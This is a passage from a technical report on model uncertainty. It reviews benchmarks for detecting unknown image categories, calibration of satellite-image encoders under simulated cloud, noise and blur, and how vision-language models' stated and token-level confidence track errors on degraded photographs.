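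A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose its logit for "will survive" is $1 + 0.2x$. At $x = 1$ the logit is 1.2 and the confidence is 77%. At $x = 10$ the confidence is 95%, and at $x = 100$ it is almost 100%. The model has learned that higher values of $x$ are better for the patient, and it extrapolates this to values that no patient could have.

Ulmer and colleagues also left certain groups out of training, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and used them as the unfamiliar data. None of the methods reliably detected these groups, except for newborns, who differed from the other patients in a larger share of measurements than any other group did. The task was still to predict whether each patient would survive, so in this report's terms these groups were shifted data, not data from an unknown category. Two simple methods that model the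 measurements did better on the extreme values, but they also had difficulty detecting many of the patient groups.

### Grading unknown categories for each model

Corruptions come in five severities, and Galil and colleagues built a similar scale for unknown categories. They took their unknown images from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection to which ImageNet's 1,000 categories belong. They removed categories that overlap in meaning with known ones, such as "bear", because ImageNet has "brown bear". They also removed "pool table" because its pictures usually show pool balls, a known category.

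The grading works separately for each classifier:

1. Take 200 images of every unknown category and set 50 of them aside for testing.
2. Average the classifier's confidence on the other 150. The higher this average, the harder the category is for that classifier to detect.
3. Sort the categories from lowest to highest average confidence, and form every group of 1,000 neighboring categories in the sorted list.
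4. Choose 11 groups at equal steps along the list, from the easiest (severity 0) to the hardest (severity 10), and test the classifier on their reserved images.

Suppose a classifier has two known categories, and its average confidence on five unknown categories is 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 80%. Grouping each pair of neighboring unknown categories gives four overlapping sets, from the 20% and 30% pair to the 60% and 80% pair. The first set has severity 0 and the last has severity 10. A different classifier would sort the categories differently, so its test set at the same severity could contain different images.

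This differs from ImageNet-C, where all classifiers are tested on the same images, but a given severity may be harder for some than for others. Tailoring the test is meant to avoid the bias of ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A for unknown categories. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they were hard for a ResNet-50 to detect, and ResNet-50 did worse on it than every other classifier that Galil and colleagues tested.

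They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers this way. The AUROC fell for all of them as severity rose and was close to chance at severity 10. One of the hardest categories was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known category. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. That error is serious only for some uses, so the benchmark's code lets users exclude such look-alikes.

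The result at severity 10 needs cautious interpretation because that group is defined as the categories on which the classifier is most confident, so the classifier must score worse there than at other severities. Contamination may also worsen the score, since images that contain a known object tend to receive high confidence, and contaminated categories should therefore be concentrated at the highest severities. If nearly all the images at severity 10 contained known objects, even a perfect detector would score about 50%. The overall contamination rate of 38.2% doesn't show how the contaminated images are distributed across severities.

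More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting images from unknown categories, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and mean AUROC. Among the most accurate fifth of classifiers, the correlations with accuracy were only 0.34 to 0.43. In that group, detection correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well a classifier separated its right answers from its wrong ones on known images. Testing accurate classifiers on images from known categories can therefore give a developer some indication of how well they will detect unknown objects.

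The effects of some methods also varied with severity, which an average would have hidden. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, helped most at severities above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at lower severities. ODIN, a detection method that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image, improved the best Vision Transformer's AUROC by 0.4% at severity 0 and by 9% at severity 10, but made some other classifiers worse. Using the entropy of the average of 30 dropout passes also improved detection, but most of the gain came from using entropy instead of confidence, and the dropout passes added only a little.

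### What pretrained models have already seen

The benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21k is hard to interpret, because Galil and colleagues took their unknown categories from the same collection. A classifier pretrained on it has already been trained on labelled examples of those categories, even though its final training left them out and it cannot give them as answers. A similar problem affects models trained on large web collections, which contain pictures of most common objects.

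Large pretrained models still do well on these tests. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models in the graded test, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's categories. Its advantage was mostly at severities below 6. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far unknowns, but the results on near unknowns were inconclusive. They also tested DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, by adding one layer for ImageNet's categories. It beat an ordinary classifier of the same size on both near and far unknowns.

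*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several pretrained vision models without further training, using test sets that included NINCO and ImageNet-O. DINOv2 again performed best. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet reduced its detection performance on three of four test sets, probably because fine-tuning trains a model only to tell the known categories apart, so it can lose features that distinguish them from anything else. Developers who fine-tune a foundation model for better accuracy should therefore measure its detection performance again.

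Some methods also train the network to be uncertain about unrelated images. On CIFAR-100, one such method raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on near unknowns but only from 77.8% to 81.4% on far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the training images, which resembled one of the near test sets. Although the categories did not overlap, what the network learned applied mostly to unknown images similar to those it had trained on.

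### A new object or just a bad picture

The uses of uncertainty described so far can conflict. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar will flag a new species, but also a blurred photograph of a known one. If the classifier would have named the blurred animal correctly, flagging it discards a correct answer. A detector that ignores blur and noise avoids this, but may miss unknown objects whose pictures differ from those of known objects in exactly these ways.

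To measure the conflict, Zhang and colleagues added shifted images to the known side of the test, a setup they call full-spectrum detection. They combined 45,000 clean ImageNet images with 10,000 from ImageNet-C, the 10,000 in ImageNetV2 and the 30,000 in ImageNet-R, and left the unknown images unchanged. AUROC on near unknowns fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for plain confidence.

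The score on the shifted images alone must be lower still. Because AUROC averages over the known images, and 47% of them are clean, a total of 60.8% implies

$$A_{\text{shifted}} = \frac{60.8 - 0.47 \times 76.0}{0.53} \approx 47\%$$

So a shifted image of a known object had slightly less than a 50% chance of getting higher confidence than an image of an unknown object. On this test, low confidence could not distinguish a cartoon of a dog from a photograph of an object whose category was not in the network's training data.

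But that low confidence may have been justified. Accuracy over all the known images fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so by the same calculation the network got only about 35% of the shifted images right. A calibrated network should therefore have a mean confidence of about 35% on them. The full-spectrum test penalizes this low confidence because it treats every shifted image as one that the detector should accept, including the roughly 65% that the network gets wrong.

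Zhang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an unusual picture of a dog unknown. They add that users usually withhold an answer when a detector flags the image, so needless flags reduce the benefit of a robust classifier. This is a good argument when the classifier is right, but a hospital or a self-driving car is better off with a flag on any wrong answer, whatever caused the error. A system meant only to prevent errors should separate right answers from everything else, while one meant to discover new species needs a detector that accepts bad pictures of known species.

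Some methods reduced the conflict. MOS arranges the categories in broader groups and classifies in two steps. Its AUROC on near unknowns fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, so although it was behind plain confidence on the standard test, it was ahead on the mixed one. Training with AugMix also helped. Combined with SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted category, it had the best full-spectrum result, 69.7%, while SHE with ordinary training reached 61.2%. AugMix makes a network less sensitive to changes in appearance, so the remaining uncertainty plausibly depends more on what the picture shows.

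### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

A single uncertainty score may be unable both to reflect how hard an image is to classify and to detect images from unknown categories. Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and cannot be reduced by more training, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A badly blurred photo of a dog should have high aleatoric uncertainty, and a photo of an unknown animal should have high epistemic uncertainty. If researchers could measure the two separately, a detector could use only epistemic uncertainty.

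Ensembles and Bayesian methods offer a way to try this, because they produce several predictions for each image. If $\bar p$ is the average of the members' predictions $p^{(m)}$, its entropy splits into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

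If two networks classifying an image as cat or dog both give 50% to each class, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one instead gives 90% to cat and the other gives 90% to dog, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but 0.33 of the entropy is aleatoric and 0.37 is epistemic because the networks disagree.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the split works in practice. They compared 19 uncertainty methods, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For all 12 methods that allow the split, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 over ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12. Images that scored high on one part tended to score high on the other, so the split added little information.

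Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data and the network has learned less about them. The team estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, well below the one they found. The formula may also contribute, because it measures lack of knowledge only by disagreement between networks, and networks trained on the same images can have the same gaps.

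To test for epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet images with corrupted ones from ImageNet-C at severity 2 and checked which methods were more uncertain about the corrupted ones. The corrupted images still belong to known categories, so the experiment doesn't show which methods can detect unknown objects. A method that becomes much more uncertain about corrupted images does well here but badly in the full-spectrum test, where ImageNet-C images count as known. It is also debatable whether corruption isolates epistemic uncertainty, since noise and blur destroy information that no amount of training can recover.

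The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, did best in that test. The team had fitted it on corruptions of that same severity, and its lead disappeared at severity 3. It did not help separate right from wrong answers on clean images, and its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. Mucsányi and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because a second score can cover what the first one misses. The Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network, so these two separately built scores overlapped much less than the two halves of the formula did.

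## Satellite-image models under simulated cloud and sensor degradation

Satellite images suffer from cloud, detector noise and smearing along the flight path. ImageNet-C imitates problems of ordinary photography, so several groups have designed corruptions for images taken from above. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies 12 such corruptions to six tasks, and *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) introduces a corrupted test set for outlining named objects in satellite images. Both measure task performance rather than calibration.

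Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also measured calibration in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Eight were pretrained on satellite data and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was a simple two-layer baseline. An encoder's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under strong corruption. The satellite-pretrained encoders also became more overconfident than the others.

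### The same small classifier for every encoder

The team froze each encoder $f$ and trained only a linear classifier on its features:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(Wz + b), \qquad z = f(x)$$

They fitted the weights $W$ and $b$ separately for each encoder on clean images, using the same classifier design and training procedure each time. Otherwise, a difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between encoders could have come from the classifier or its training rather than from the features.

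Published results for satellite models often lack such control. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark under nominally the same protocol. The results differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases, and by at least 10 points in 18.

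Using the same classifier for every encoder does not separate the effect of pretraining data from the effects of architecture and size. The results also apply only to frozen encoders, since fine-tuning the whole network could change its calibration.

The study used four classification datasets and five segmentation datasets, where a small trained decoder assigns a category to every pixel.

### Cloud, noise and blur in five grades

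| Corruption | How the team simulated it | From grade 1 to grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | Random cloud patterns laid over the image | Cloud covers from about 20% of pixels to all of them |
| Sensor noise | Random errors in light counting and electronic readout | Both errors grow |
| Motion blur | Each pixel becomes the average of a horizontal strip | Strips of 3, 5, 9, 15 and 21 pixels |

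For the clouds, the team used the simulator that Czerkawski, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *SatelliteCloudGenerator*, built from Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics. It places random slopes on a grid and interpolates between them, which gives a smooth pattern. Adding coarse and fine patterns produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 (clear) and 1 (opaque), and the cloudy image is

$$I_{\text{cloudy}} = (1-M)\,I_{\text{clear}} + M\,I_{\text{cloud}}$$

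The sensor noise has two parts. A detector counts particles of light, and such counts vary randomly even if the scene does not change. Reading out the count then adds an error of its own. For a pixel value $x$,

$$\tilde x = \frac{\text{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \text{Var}(\tilde x) = \frac{x}{\eta} + \sigma^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Higher grades have a lower $\eta$, which means less light, and a higher $\sigma$. Unlike the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, this noise has a larger variance in bright areas.

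The team left simulated cloud out of the segmentation tests. In one of the datasets used for those tests, CloudSEN12, the model's task is to find clouds, so adding a cloud would change the correct answer.

As in ImageNet-C, the same grade can mean different amounts of damage. The team tuned cloud opacity to each dataset and noise to each type of sensor. A 21-pixel blur covers 210 meters of ground if a pixel is 10 meters wide, but only 10.5 meters if it is half a meter wide. Comparing corruption families is also risky because their ranking can change between benchmarks. Motion blur did the least harm at grade 3, with a mean accuracy of 66%, compared with 34% under cloud and 15% under noise. It did the most harm in *REOBench*, where one of the best models fell from 97% accuracy to 71% under motion blur, but only to about 96% under cloud or Gaussian noise.

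The realism of Perlin clouds is disputed. *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Cloud Removal in Global and All-Season Sentinel-2 Imagery* (2020) points out that earlier simulations added the same cloud to every wavelength band, although real clouds look different in different bands. *U-TILISE* (2023) avoids Perlin clouds, citing evidence that cloud-removal methods trained on them fail on real ones. The newer simulator can adjust brightness band by band. With this adjustment, Czerkawski and colleagues trained a cloud detector only on simulated clouds. Its balanced accuracy on real clouds was 0.78, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained on real clouds. This supports using the simulator for cloud detection, but doesn't show that its clouds affect a land-cover classifier's confidence as real ones would.

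### Clean rankings say little about shifted ones

Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders on clean images and again on corrupted images, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The last column of the table converts tau back into the share of the 120 pairs that kept their order, which would average 50% for random rankings.

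| First ranking | Second ranking | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, cloud grade 3 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Accuracy, clean | ECE, cloud grade 3 | 0.27 | 64% |
| ECE, clean | ECE, cloud grade 3 | 0.07 | 54% |
| ECE, clean | ECE, cloud grade 5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| ECE, cloud grade 3 | ECE, cloud grade 5 | 0.72 | 86% |
| Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise grade 3 | 0.05 | 53% |
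| Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise grade 5 | −0.13 | 44% |

In all three corruption families, the encoder rankings agreed less with the clean rankings as severity increased. The exact tau values are uncertain, because two unrelated rankings of 16 encoders would have a tau of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. But the rankings under cloud aren't random, since those at grades 3 and 5 agree well with each other. A few labeled cloudy test images would therefore be more useful for choosing an encoder than many more clean ones.

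Part of the instability arises because six of the encoders were nearly tied on clean images, with ECEs between 0.023 and 0.027. Differences that small can easily be due to chance. Across all the encoders, ECE ranged from 0.020 to 0.064 on clean images and from 0.09 to 0.65 under grade 3 cloud.

Segmentation gave similar results under sensor noise. When encoders were ranked by per-pixel ECE, the tau between clean and noisy rankings fell from about 0.57 at grade 1 to about 0.05 at grade 3. Rankings by segmentation quality fell almost as fast, so calibration rankings are not always the less stable ones. The amount of training data also affected the order of the encoders, as rankings based on 1% and 75% of the data agreed fairly well on accuracy (tau 0.75) but poorly on ECE (tau 0.28).

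The next table gives average results over the four classification datasets for a few encoders and the two groups.

| | Clean accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud 3 | ECE, cloud 5 | ECE, noise 3 | ECE, blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi (satellite) | 82.5% | 0.062 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Clay (satellite) | 84.9% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
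| ViT-L/16 (photographs) | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Swin-Tiny (photographs) | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mean of 8 satellite encoders | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mean of 7 photograph encoders | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had the two highest ECEs on clean images, but under grade 3 cloud Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of all 16 models and Prithvi was one of the worst. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, like the newer ImageNet models described earlier. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images increased Swin-Tiny's ECE by 0.07 at grade 3 and 0.08 at grade 5, as expected if scaling had raised its confidence. After scaling, Swin-Tiny still had the lowest ECE at grade 3, but at grade 5 its ECE was about 0.40, compared with about 0.36 for ViT-L/16. Its lead under heavy cloud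 therefore came from its low initial confidence.

The satellite group had a higher mean ECE than the photograph group at every grade of every corruption. Satellite images often have bands beyond visible light, which only some encoders can use, so the fairest comparison is on the two datasets where every encoder received the same color images. On clean images from those datasets, ECE was 0.023 for the satellite group and 0.024 for the photograph group. Under cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group at grade 3, and to 0.60 and 0.39 at grade 5.

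### Do insensitive features cause overconfidence?

Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite encoders' features change too little under corruption. The classifier receives only these features as input, so if they hardly change, its confidence won't fall. Yet accuracy falls about as much as it does for the other group, so the features must still lose the information that separates the categories.

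They measured the change with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the features of $N$ clean images, one image per row, and $Y$ the features of their corrupted copies. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when images that had similar features before the corruption still have similar features after it. It is 1 if the arrangement of the images is unchanged, apart from rotation, overall scaling or a common shift.

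| Average over the group | Satellite encoders | Photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, grade 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CKA, grade 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between an image's feature change and its confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Images with above-median feature change, over 90% confidence and a wrong answer | 14% | 6% |

The third row shows that confidence fell slightly for images whose features changed more, but this drop was smaller in the satellite group. Across 15 encoders, higher CKA was correlated with a larger increase in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and grade. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant.

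CKA does not detect a corruption that shifts every image's features by the same amount, even though such a shift can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose an encoder gives a single feature, −2 for forest and +2 for city, and the classifier uses it as the logit for "city". It classifies both correctly with 88% confidence. A corruption then adds 5 to the feature for every image, so forests get 3 and cities get 7. The differences between images are unchanged, so CKA between the clean and corrupted features is exactly 1, but the classifier now labels everything a city. If half the images show forest, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while its average confidence rises to about 98%.

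In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on images of white blood cells from different scanners and laboratories. The main change they could measure was a shift in the average value of each feature, which centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores.

The correlations also can't show that insensitive features cause overconfidence. The photograph and satellite encoders differ in architecture, size and training recipe as well as in pretraining data, and any of these differences could produce a correlation between CKA and ECE across all the encoders. For example, photograph encoders often train on blurred and recolored images, while many satellite encoders train mainly with cropping, flipping and hidden patches, so familiarity with blur could explain part of the gap. The 15 combinations use the same encoders,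 so they are not 15 independent tests. Panopticon is a clear exception, with a CKA of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident errors, about 3%. A proper test would need encoders that differ only in their pretraining images, so Lehmann and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

The pretraining method may matter too. In *REOBench*, satellite-image models that learned by filling in hidden parts of images lost over 20 points of scene-classification accuracy on average, while models trained to match images with text mostly lost 5 to 8 points.

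### Three attempted repairs

Temperature scaling, again fitted only on clean images, left the satellite group's ECE under grade 3 cloud at about 0.40 and raised the other group's from 0.241 to 0.251. At grade 5, it improved the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), but only eight of the 16 encoders improved, and almost all of the average gain came from Prithvi.

Ensembles of five linear classifiers on the same frozen features lowered ECE by about 0.02 on average at grade 3 and 0.03 at grade 5. At grade 5, ECE fell from 0.62 to about 0.44 for OLMoEarth-Base, a satellite encoder, but rose slightly for Prithvi. This is a weak test of deep ensembles because the members don't differ in how they extract features from the image. The team also used a different optimizer for the members than for the single classifier, so not every change is due to averaging.

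The third repair replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages predictions over many functions that fit the training data. The Gaussian process was about as accurate as the linear classifier and roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. If it is underconfident on clean images, as seems likely, part of the improvement under cloud came from lower confidence on every image.

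### Deferring the least confident tenth

At cloud grade 5, mean accuracy was 15% and mean ECE was about 0.50. Almost every encoder was overconfident, so mean confidence must have been around 65%. Lehmann and colleagues let each model defer the 10% of images on which it was least confident. The accuracy gain from deferral shrank toward zero as severity rose, and they conclude that deferral cannot avoid confident errors.

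Some of that decline is unavoidable. The models still had to classify 90% of the images, so even if they would have misclassified every deferred image, deferral could raise accuracy only from $a$ to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. At grade 5, even perfect deferral would have raised accuracy from 15% to just under 17%.

The team's other measure averages the error rate among answered images over all coverage levels and subtracts the average for a perfect ordering. For a random ordering, this excess equals $-a\ln a$, so the published values can be put on a common scale.

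| | Clean | Cloud 3 | Cloud 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from deferring 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess error, measured | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess error, random ordering | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Measured as a share of random | 26% | 51% | 71% |

These shares are approximate because they use accuracies averaged over the encoders. They show that confidence became worse at picking out errors but was still better than chance at grade 5. A user would have to defer most images at that grade, but a confidence of about 65% gives little indication of this.

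### Real shifts, and signals other than confidence

*EarthShift*, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, tested eight satellite models on real changes of place, time and sensor. The models did about 20% worse than on familiar data and were no more robust than general vision models. The second result agrees with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that satellite pretraining gave no advantage in accuracy under shift. *EarthShift* did not test calibration.

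The blood-cell study found a similar failure without simulation. When Sharma and Tapadiva tested their classifiers on data from other sources, mean ECE rose from 0.004 to 0.35. Temperature scaling fitted on the original source reduced it only to 0.32, while scaling fitted on labelled images from the new source reduced it to 0.07. The best encoder on familiar data ranked tenth of 15 on one of the new datasets. The study also shows that simulated tests can miss real failures, because features from the same family of encoders hardly changed under artificial stain corruptions, yet the encoders' accuracy dropped sharply on images from a real new scanner.

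Confidence failed as a warning, so some groups use other signals. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) detects unfamiliar satellite images from a network's internal activations, and *SHRUG-FM* (2025) combines detection of unfamiliar inputs with uncertainty estimates. Such a detector could catch a shift common to all images, which CKA misses, because it can compare each new image with the training data. It would have more trouble if the encoder's features really did stay the same under cloud.

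## Vision-language models asked about degraded photographs

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer as text. It has no fixed list of categories with a probability for each, so researchers have to measure its confidence either by asking it to give a number from 0 to 100 with its answer (stated confidence) or by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer (internal confidence). The model may also refuse to answer, which a classifier cannot do.

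In most tests so far, the models' stated confidence hardly fell as the pictures got worse. Their internal confidence was usually a better indicator of wrong answers, but it also stayed high in small models when the object was barely visible to them, even as accuracy dropped to chance.

### Reading confidence from words

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability given the picture, the question and the tokens before it. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages these probabilities over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

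$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and the question, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens already written. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 98%, the average is 74%. Other studies use the geometric mean, which is 70%, while the probability of the whole answer is 49%. None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is right. In open-ended questions, for example, a model may divide nearly all its probability between "sofa" and "couch", which name the same object. Internal confidence can still be useful for ranking answers, and the error-detection AUROC measures how well it does this.

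Stated confidence needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any model. Many companies do not give access to token probabilities.

### Three proprietary models

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at the usual five severities. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, which came to 3,744 queries across the three models and 16 versions of each picture. They checked the answers by hand.

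On the easy questions, mean stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every severity. Most confidence values were between 80% and 100%, whether or not the answer was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity for all three models and all three corruptions, but only slightly for blur and compression. On the hard questions, ECE rose clearly for all three corruptions. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered that a sheep had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. With noise at severity 2, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

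For the counting tasks, the team asked the models for a range that would contain the true number 95% of the time. The ranges usually contained it less than 25% of the time, even for undamaged pictures. The models' best guesses were often close, but their ranges were too narrow.

With only 29 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about 9 points, so a result at one severity means little. The trend is more reliable because it appeared in every combination of model and corruption.

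### How refusals change the score

Refusals became more common at high severities. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded them when calculating accuracy and mean confidence, reasoning that a refusal is neither right nor wrong. GPT-4 Vision refused far more of the hard questions than the other two models and had the lowest ECE, so they concluded that refusing can improve calibration. But refusals don't fully explain its lower ECE, because all three models refused about equally often on the easy questions with noise and still differed in ECE.

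With this scoring, each model's ECE also comes from a different set of pictures. Suppose two models would each get 40 of 100 badly corrupted pictures right, with 85% confidence in every answer. Model A answers all 100. Model B refuses 40, and would have got only 4 of those right.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B, refusals left out | Model B, refusals counted as wrong with 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
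| Pictures scored | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Mean confidence | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| ECE | 45 points | 25 points | 15 points |

Model B's refusals are useful, since they avoid 36 errors and lose only 4 right answers. But its stated confidence is as uninformative as A's, and its ECE depends heavily on how the researcher treats the refusals. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting both the share of pictures answered and the accuracy on those pictures.

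Missing answers can also distort tests of newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in language models, lists 600 answers for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 488 for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano got 70.5% of those 488 right. Its accuracy on all 600 could be from 57%, if the 112 missing answers were all wrong, to 76%, if they were all right.

How often a model refuses also depends on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on predicting the outcomes of simulated physics videos, some of which hid the decisive moment or ended too early. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort declined to answer 10% of the unanswerable questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30%. When instructed to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, they declined 57% and 83%. Refusals on answerable questions stayed below 5% for both models. A low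 refusal rate under an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show that a model cannot recognize missing evidence.

### Proprietary models of 2026

Newer models have since replaced the three that Borszukovszki and colleagues tested. Kim and Moon (2026) ran the closest test of those models' current successors in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* They asked 27 open and six proprietary models to predict their accuracy before answering any questions. For degraded pictures, they showed each model three examples at one level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

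Kim and Moon compared the accuracy losses that models predicted with a reference, the average loss of other open models at the same level of damage. Under blur, compression, noise and hidden areas, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the true loss than the reference was. The open models' predictions were 15 points further on average. Most open models overestimated the harm from blur and hidden areas.

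Across 11 kinds of visual task, the open models were overconfident, predicting 84% accuracy on average and reaching 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy by 18 and 12 percentage points. Because these predictions cover groups of questions, they don't show whether a model is less confident in the particular answers it gets wrong on a noisy picture.

Two of the proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, return token probabilities. Kim and Moon checked whether these probabilities were higher on the kinds of task where a model did better than other models' results would suggest. The correlation was 0.78 for Luna and 0.49 for Terra, compared with −0.03 and −0.45 for the accuracies the two models had predicted. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 11 kinds of task, but the difference between token probabilities and predicted accuracies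 is large.

A calibration test of such models also needs pictures damaged enough to cause errors. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 74% under strong visual noise, but was still 84% under defocus blur and 85% at low resolution. The questions came with sound as well as pictures, and the sound may have made up for some of the lost detail.

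### Two small models and 100 food photographs

Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers, using two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models chose the name of the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options. He degraded the photographs in six ways that resemble problems with phone cameras (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution), each at three levels of severity.

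Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In the most severe low-light condition, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its internal confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84. SmolVLM gave a readable stated confidence in only one of 15 trial replies.

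The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL. The number of errors follows from the accuracy on 100 pictures.

| Condition | Errors | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Rotation, grade 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Reduced resolution, grade 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare, grade 3 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
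| Low light, grade 2 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, grade 3 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence was much better than the other signal at finding errors, except in the strongest low light, where neither worked well. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the model made only one error in each, so each AUROC shows only where that error ranks. Resampling the same 100 pictures cannot show how much the result would change with a different error. The results for motion blur and reduced resolution at grade 3 are better evidence because they include seven and eight errors, respectively, and their intervals do not overlap either.

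Temperature scaling made the worst case worse. On clean pictures the model was underconfident, with about 90% stated confidence and 99% accuracy, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence. Treating the stated number as the probability of a single event, the correction is

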